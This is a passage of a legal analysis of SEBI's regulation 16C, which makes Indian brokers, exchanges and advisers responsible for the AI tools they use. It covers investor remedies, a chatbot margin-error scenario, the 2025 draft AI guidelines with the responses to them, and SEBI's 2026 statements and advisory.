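Regulation 16C gives investors no right to compensation and no procedure for claiming it. An investor can first complain to the firm. The Intermediaries Regulations give an intermediary 45 days to deal with a complaint, and the SEBI Act has a separate penalty for failing to do so. A refund ordered by SEBI under regulation 35 would help some investors, but it is designed to return money a firm has collected from them, not to cover losses caused by an AI tool's wrong answer.

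A client seeking to recover actual losses would more likely use mediation, conciliation or arbitration. SEBI's *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Research Analysts) Regulations, 2014* (2014) require these processes for all disputes between analysts and their clients. SEBI also requires investment advisers to keep a deposit that can be used if they fail to pay what they owe after such proceedings. A broker's client would probably use a similar route. The client would still have to prove the loss and its cause, but could cite regulation 16C if the broker tried to blame its supplier. It is unclear whether an arbitrator would have to accept that argument, because the regulation expressly provides only for action by SEBI.

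### One chatbot, three failures

Suppose a broker buys a chatbot that answers clients' questions and calculates margin for the broker's staff. Margin is the money or securities a client must deposit to cover possible losses. First, a fault on the supplier's servers exposes the names and holdings of 2,000 clients. The data duty makes the broker responsible, even though the supplier ran the servers. On the strict reading, the leak is itself the violation. On the fault reading, SEBI would have to show that the broker did something wrong, such as handing over more data than the chatbot needed. The broker can claim its costs from the supplier if their contract allows. The clients may struggle to put a figure on their loss.

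A month later, the chatbot calculates that a client needs 500,000 rupees of margin. The correct figure is 300,000, and the client has deposited 350,000. The broker thinks the client is 150,000 rupees short and sells some of the client's shares, whose price then rises by 10 per cent. This is the clearest case under the output duty, because the broker itself relied on the wrong figure. If it sold shares worth 150,000 rupees, the client missed a gain of 15,000 rupees and can claim it in arbitration. If the chatbot had set the margin too low, the broker might have collected less than the market's rules require, and the duty to comply with the law would also apply.

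Finally, the chatbot correctly tells another client that an option will expire worthless unless the share price passes 1,000 rupees by Thursday. The client buys it anyway and loses the whole amount. On the most plausible reading, the broker is not responsible for the loss because the output was correct. The result could change if the chatbot had added that the option was a good choice for this client. That would be a recommendation, and the older suitability rule would require the broker to have reasonable grounds for it, even if the facts were accurate. Under the third duty in regulation 16C, the broker could not then avoid responsibility for the recommendation by attributing it to the chatbot.

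### Exchanges, depositories, advisers and analysts

SEBI adopted almost identical rules for market infrastructure institutions in two other notifications dated 6 February 2025. The rule for stock exchanges and clearing corporations is numbered 39B, as proposed (notification GN/2025/227, reprinted in TaxGuru's *Securities Contracts (Regulation) (Stock Exchanges and Clearing Corporations) (Amendment) Regulations, 2025*, 2025). The rule for depositories is 82AA, although SEBI had proposed it as 82B (notification GN/2025/225).

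The depositories' AI rule took effect as soon as the official gazette published it, under a proviso reproduced in TaxGuru's *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Depositories and Participants) (Amendment) Regulations, 2025* (2025). SEBI lists the notification under 10 February 2025, the day regulation 16C took effect. SCC Online's *SEBI Depositories and Participants Amendment Regulations* (2025) and Fox Mandal's note wrongly give the rule's starting date as 1 April 2025, which is when the notification's provisions on fees took effect.

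Both rules impose the same three duties, but neither has an enforcement clause like regulation 16C's, so SEBI would have to rely on its general powers over these institutions. The omission probably makes little difference to whether SEBI can act, but it leaves the choice of sanction less clear. Suspending a major exchange would stop much of the market, while a suspended broker's clients can go elsewhere.

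Investment advisers and research analysts came under their own AI rules slightly earlier, on 16 December 2024. An adviser who uses AI tools to serve clients is solely responsible for the security, confidentiality and integrity of client data, for "investment advice based on output" of the tools and for compliance with the law. The rule for analysts is nearly the same, but covers research services instead of advice. Both groups are registered under section 12, so regulation 16C binds them too.

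The rule for advisers avoids one of regulation 16C's main ambiguities by attaching responsibility to the advice the client receives, so it doesn't matter whether the adviser "relied upon" or "dealt with" the AI output behind it. Advisers and analysts must also tell clients how extensively they use AI and have their compliance audited every year. Regulation 16C doesn't require disclosure, so a broker can comply without telling clients that a program is answering their questions.

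## Criticism and SEBI's plans for detailed AI guidelines, 2025 to 2026

Regulation 16C makes securities firms responsible for the AI tools they use but doesn't tell them how to choose, test or supervise those tools. One published criticism is that the rule is too burdensome for ordinary tools, and another is that it does too little for a market as large as India's. In June 2025 SEBI published draft guidelines that partly address both criticisms. No news report up to early December 2026 shows that SEBI has issued the final version.

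### Too heavy for chatbots, too light for the market

Bharucha & Partners objects that SEBI imposed the same obligations on every use of AI. In its view, this risks treating a chatbot like a program that executes investment decisions, and could stifle innovation and slow AI adoption. It suggests that SEBI consider the approach of the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four risk levels and varies the obligations by level. A standard chatbot would count as low-risk and automated investing as high-risk.

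The law firm gives no example of a company that abandoned a tool because of the rule. A chatbot that explains how to fill in a form is low-risk, but one that quotes margin requirements can cost a client money. Uncertainty is the heavier burden, as with ASIFMA's complaint about over-regulation, and it might lead a small broker to give up a simple tool.

In *Accountability for AI and ML outcomes in regulated entities*, a newspaper article from March 2025, Miglani (2025) argued that SEBI had shifted the entire responsibility onto the users of AI and that this was not enough. Miglani cites the turnover in equity futures and options (contracts whose value depends on share prices) on the National Stock Exchange of India, which was about 601 trillion rupees, or roughly 7 trillion US dollars, from April 2024 to 21 March 2025.

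Turnover is a poor measure of the danger from AI because it doesn't show how much investors could lose or how many of the trades involved AI. But the size of the market matters to the choice between liability and active oversight. A faulty program can send thousands of orders before anyone notices, and the losses may exceed what the broker can repay or fall on people who were never its clients. In those cases, holding the broker responsible afterwards would achieve less than catching the fault in advance.

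The two criticisms are compatible, because SEBI could supervise the more dangerous uses of AI closely and ask less of the others, roughly as it proposed in 2025.

### The 2025 draft guidelines

SEBI released the draft on 20 June 2025, four months after regulation 16C took effect, and accepted comments until 11 July. A working group had prepared the recommendations after studying Indian and foreign principles. Much of the text closely follows a 2021 report by IOSCO, the global body of securities regulators, on supervising firms that use AI.

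SEBI proposed lighter treatment, which it called "regulatory lite", for AI that does not directly affect clients. Its examples were internal compliance, surveillance and advanced cyber security tools.

| Subject | What a firm would have to do | Included in the lighter treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior management | Make a senior manager with technical knowledge responsible for overseeing AI | No |
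| Expertise | Keep an internal team able to monitor and explain the models | Yes |
| Third-party providers | Monitor them, and sign agreements with performance indicators and remedies | No |
| Disclosure | Tell affected clients about a tool's purpose, risks, limits, accuracy and fees | No |
| Testing | Test before release and keep monitoring afterwards | Yes |
| Accuracy | Review tools periodically and share accuracy results with SEBI | Yes |
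| Independent audit | Have people outside the development team audit the tools, and send SEBI the findings | No |
| Fairness | Avoid favouring one group of clients, and remove biases from data | No |
| Data security | Adopt a clear policy and report breaches | Yes |

The accuracy results and audit findings would address part of Miglani's complaint. The 2019 returns had no field for errors, so SEBI would for the first time receive regular information on how well the tools work.

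SEBI seems to have made a mistake in the list of clauses for the lighter treatment. The list includes a clause 5.1(n), but that part of the draft ends at (m). It also leaves out clause (h), on independent audit, and includes clause (i), on users' autonomy and sensitivity to different cultures, an odd requirement for a cyber security tool. Perhaps SEBI deleted a clause late in the drafting and forgot to correct the references. In that case, it may have meant to include audits and the present clause (m), on obeying existing law.

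SEBI would also draw the line between the two treatments differently from how Bharucha & Partners wanted. Its examples of AI that may directly affect clients include "advisory and support services", so a chatbot for clients would fall under the full treatment. Surveillance would fall under the lighter one, although a false alarm could lead a broker to block an innocent client's account. In either case, the firm would remain responsible for the tool under regulation 16C.

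IOSCO wanted a firm's contract with a third-party provider to clarify "the responsibility of the service provider". SEBI left out those words but kept IOSCO's performance indicators and remedies for poor performance, and added that services from a provider count as the firm's own. This fits the view that "solely responsible" in regulation 16C concerns what a firm owes to SEBI and investors. If SEBI had thought "solely" released providers from all responsibility, it probably would not have told firms to secure remedies against them.

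An annex covers dangers that no single firm can control. If many brokers rent the same model and it fails, regulation 16C makes each broker responsible for its own part, but none could have prevented the wider disruption. SEBI suggests having firms report the names of their AI providers, so that it can see when too many depend on one company, designating dominant providers as critical, and using "kill switches" to stop a system that misbehaves. These were only "possible control measures" that firms "may refer" to.

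### Before and after a failure

The draft guidelines mostly set out precautions against AI errors, while regulation 16C determines who is responsible after an error occurs. Under the draft, the broker whose chatbot set a client's margin at 500,000 rupees instead of 300,000 would first have put the chatbot through "shadow testing", in which it processes real requests but the firm does not act on its answers. Comparing those answers with the existing margin calculations might have exposed the error. A designated senior manager would have been responsible for overseeing the test. If the chatbot went wrong only after its release, continuous monitoring might still have caught the error before the broker sold the client's shares. Once the broker has relied on the wrong figure, regulation 16C makes the broker responsible for the chatbot's output, whatever tests it ran.

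Under the draft, firms would also store input and output data for at least five years and keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct events in order, so SEBI could see what the chatbot had calculated and when. The draft gives clients no right to see these records, so a client in arbitration might still depend on the broker to produce them.

SEBI did not mention regulation 16C in the draft or promise that a firm following the guidelines would escape liability. The effect of following them therefore depends on whether regulation 16C makes firms liable only when they are at fault. If it does, a firm's tests and audits would be its best evidence that it had behaved responsibly; otherwise, the firm could use them only to argue for leniency from SEBI.

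IndiaCorpLaw's *From Algorithms to Accountability* (2025) criticises the draft for not establishing who is accountable for harm caused by AI. Regulation 16C already addresses much of this, because it makes the firm responsible even for a tool it bought. The criticism is fairer on compensation, since neither the regulation nor the draft explains when a client can recover a loss. The article also describes SEBI as proposing a governance framework approved by each firm's board, but the draft calls only for oversight by senior management.

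### Responses to the draft

Two organisations published specific requests in response to the 2025 draft. Their comments are therefore not evidence of what the industry thought of the 2024 proposal that became regulation 16C.

In comments submitted in July 2025, the Data Security Council of India, a data protection industry body, asked for clear definitions of "AI/ML models" and "AI/ML systems", audits that focus on high-risk uses, and data retention rules that ease the burden on smaller firms (DSCI, 2025). It wanted firms to report only incidents above a threshold of importance. It also asked SEBI to aim to reduce bias rather than eliminate it, which is sensible because no firm could prove that its data contained no bias.

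DSCI's request to replace "reconstruct" with "simulate" in the context of validating systems is harder to accept. Running a model again may be enough to check how it generally behaves. But a generative model can give a different answer to the same question, so a simulation might not show what the model told a particular client. If the change extended to the logs, it would make them less useful in a dispute.

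CFA Society India, an association of investment professionals, responded to each clause of the draft and agreed with most of them. It "strongly" agreed that firms should remain accountable for their providers and called this principle "non-negotiable". ASIFMA, by contrast, asked for shared liability, perhaps partly because it represents institutions that would bear the liability themselves.

The society mainly asked SEBI to separate critical uses, such as deciding what to buy and sell, from ancillary ones, such as summarising data. It considered service agreements unrealistic for widely used tools like ChatGPT, and a small fund manager has little hope of negotiating special terms with OpenAI. The lighter treatment in SEBI's draft would already remove the need for an agreement when staff use such a tool for purely internal work. It would not cover sales material, another of the society's examples,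 if that material reaches clients.

The society also wanted to replace "accuracy" with a broader term such as "effectiveness" or "stability", because the right measure depends on the model's purpose. For example, if one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, a program that never raises an alarm is 99.9 per cent accurate but detects no fraud. But "effectiveness" is just as vague until somebody chooses a measure, and a firm allowed to choose its own could pick one that makes its model look good.

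The society wanted stricter record-keeping rules than SEBI had proposed, with firms keeping records for more than five years and saving the exact version of each model. DSCI wanted lighter retention requirements for small firms.

Sandeep Parekh, managing partner of Finsec Law Advisors, was more doubtful about the whole approach. Parekh (2025) argued that the real challenge is for firms to build the internal teams, audit trails and technical capacity that the draft assumes. He suggested that SEBI look at its February 2025 framework for automated trading by retail investors, which created a regulated class of "algo providers", companies that supply trading strategies. A similar class for AI providers would let regulators deal with the companies that understand the tools best, and would spare hundreds of small brokers examining the same product separately. It would work better for companies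 that sell trading software to Indian brokers than for foreign developers of general language models, for which those brokers are minor customers.

### Hackers with AI, and the data duty

In May 2026 SEBI sent exchanges, brokers, funds and most other regulated firms a circular about AI tools that find weaknesses in software, titled *Advisory on Emerging Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools for Vulnerability Detection*. It names Claude Mythos, a model made by the US company Anthropic. SEBI warned that such tools let attackers find and exploit existing flaws quickly and on a large scale, and that they may also threaten the confidentiality of data.

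SEBI set up a task force with representatives of exchanges, other market institutions and regulated firms to devise a common defence. It also told firms to install the latest security updates immediately, audit their systems regularly and press their providers for timely fixes. Exchanges and depositories must instruct their members' approved software vendors to assess the new risks and add safeguards. This lets SEBI influence some technology companies indirectly, even though regulation 16C places no duty on them.

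The circular does not mention regulation 16C, whose data duty applies when a firm itself uses AI. If a hacker uses AI to break into a broker's ordinary client database, the broker has probably not breached regulation 16C, though it may have broken SEBI's cyber security rules. The data duty does apply if the hacker steals clients' conversations from the broker's chatbot. If the regulation is read to require fault, a broker that had ignored an available security update would have a weak defence.

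SEBI also encouraged firms to use AI to find their own weaknesses and asked them to prepare long-term plans for doing so. A firm that does so becomes responsible for another AI tool, including when the firm relies on the tool's wrong report that a system is safe.

### The promised guidelines

In March 2026, *SEBI Chief Warns* (Zarabi, 2026) reported the view of SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, that intermediaries must be responsible for their use of AI and that it needs safeguards and disclosures. He went further on 12 June in a speech to a market summit, *Navigating Volatility in a New World Order* (Pandey, 2026), where he said SEBI would issue "detailed guidelines", according to ICAI's *Sebi to issue guidelines on responsible use of AI in capital markets* (2026).

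On 19 August, Pandey told an industry conference that every regulated firm "remains fully responsible" for any AI tool it uses, whether it developed or bought the tool, as IANS's *AI use by SEBI-regulated entities remains their responsibility for using tools* (2026) reported. This restates regulation 16C with "fully" in place of "solely". "Fully" is arguably clearer because it allows for a provider to have obligations to the firm as well, but a speech cannot change the regulation.

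In the same speech, Pandey promised the guidelines "shortly", according to News Arena India (2026), and described a tiered framework with human oversight, data controls and kill switches. The annex to the 2025 draft only suggested kill switches, so SEBI appears to have given them more weight since. Three days later, in the column *AI Roulette*, Dewan welcomed the plan but asked on what basis AI could be accountable for the advice it gives. Regulation 16C makes the firm accountable, not the AI, but it is still difficult to show that the advice was wrong when nobody can fully explain how the tool produced it.

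By 24 October SEBI was "finalising" the guidelines, according to IANS's *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms* (2026). It was also exploring an AI sandbox for testing new tools under controlled conditions, which Bharucha & Partners had suggested, and examining compliance requirements for brokers that would vary with a firm's size, exposure to clients and reliance on technology.

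On 14 November Pandey again said the guidelines would come soon and would cover disclosures, firms' accountability and human oversight of critical decisions ("human-in-the-loop"). Business Standard's *Sebi plans AI guardrails for capital markets, focus on investor protection* (2026) reported the statement the next day. A week later, Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) still described SEBI as preparing them. By early December, nearly seventeen months had passed since the deadline for comments on the draft.

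VCCircle's *SEBI weighs domestic AI model for securities trading, says Chairman Tuhin Pandey* (2026) reported in October that SEBI might develop an AI model for the securities market, governed in India and run as digital public infrastructure, a shared system that many firms can use. In November, Pandey said the work was at an early stage and aimed to make secure and affordable tools available, particularly to smaller firms, according to Business Standard's *Sebi studies domestic AI model to make regulatory tools cheaper, safer* (2026). A committee was also examining safeguards against hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

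A shared model could help the small firms that Parekh and others worried about. But regulation 16C has no exception for tools that SEBI promotes, so a small broker would be solely responsible for the output of a model it had little say in designing. If most brokers adopted it, the market would also depend heavily on one model, a danger SEBI described in the annex to its 2025 draft.

### Enforcement and firms' conduct

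As of early December 2026, SEBI and the Securities Appellate Tribunal have no known orders applying regulation 16C, though one may have gone unnoticed because many orders get no press coverage. The lack of known orders is weak evidence that firms have been careful. Proceedings are slow, and SEBI may need to inspect or investigate a firm first, so a case about a failure in early 2026 could easily still be open. SEBI may also prefer to use older rules, such as those on suitability or cyber security, whose meaning is more settled.

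IndiaCorpLaw's article on the 2025 draft cites SEBI's action against the broker OPG Securities as an example of the dangers of opaque algorithmic access. That case concerned colocation, in which brokers place their servers at an exchange to trade faster. The events took place years before regulation 16C existed, and the case does not help to interpret the regulation.

It is also unclear whether firms have rewritten their contracts with providers or changed how they govern AI, though law firms have recommended such changes. Nair and Saboo, of the law firm Juris Corp, write that institutions using AI must keep effective control over approving, monitoring and suspending their models. Commenting on the draft guidelines, CFA Society India warned that unclear rules could lead compliance departments to ban AI tools altogether.

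Contracts in which providers agreed to cover a firm's losses or hand over logs for inspection would be better evidence, but regulation 16C might not be the reason for those terms. Nair and Saboo also cite draft guidance on managing model risk that India's central bank published in June 2026. A bank that acts as a depository participant might renegotiate its contracts because of that guidance instead.
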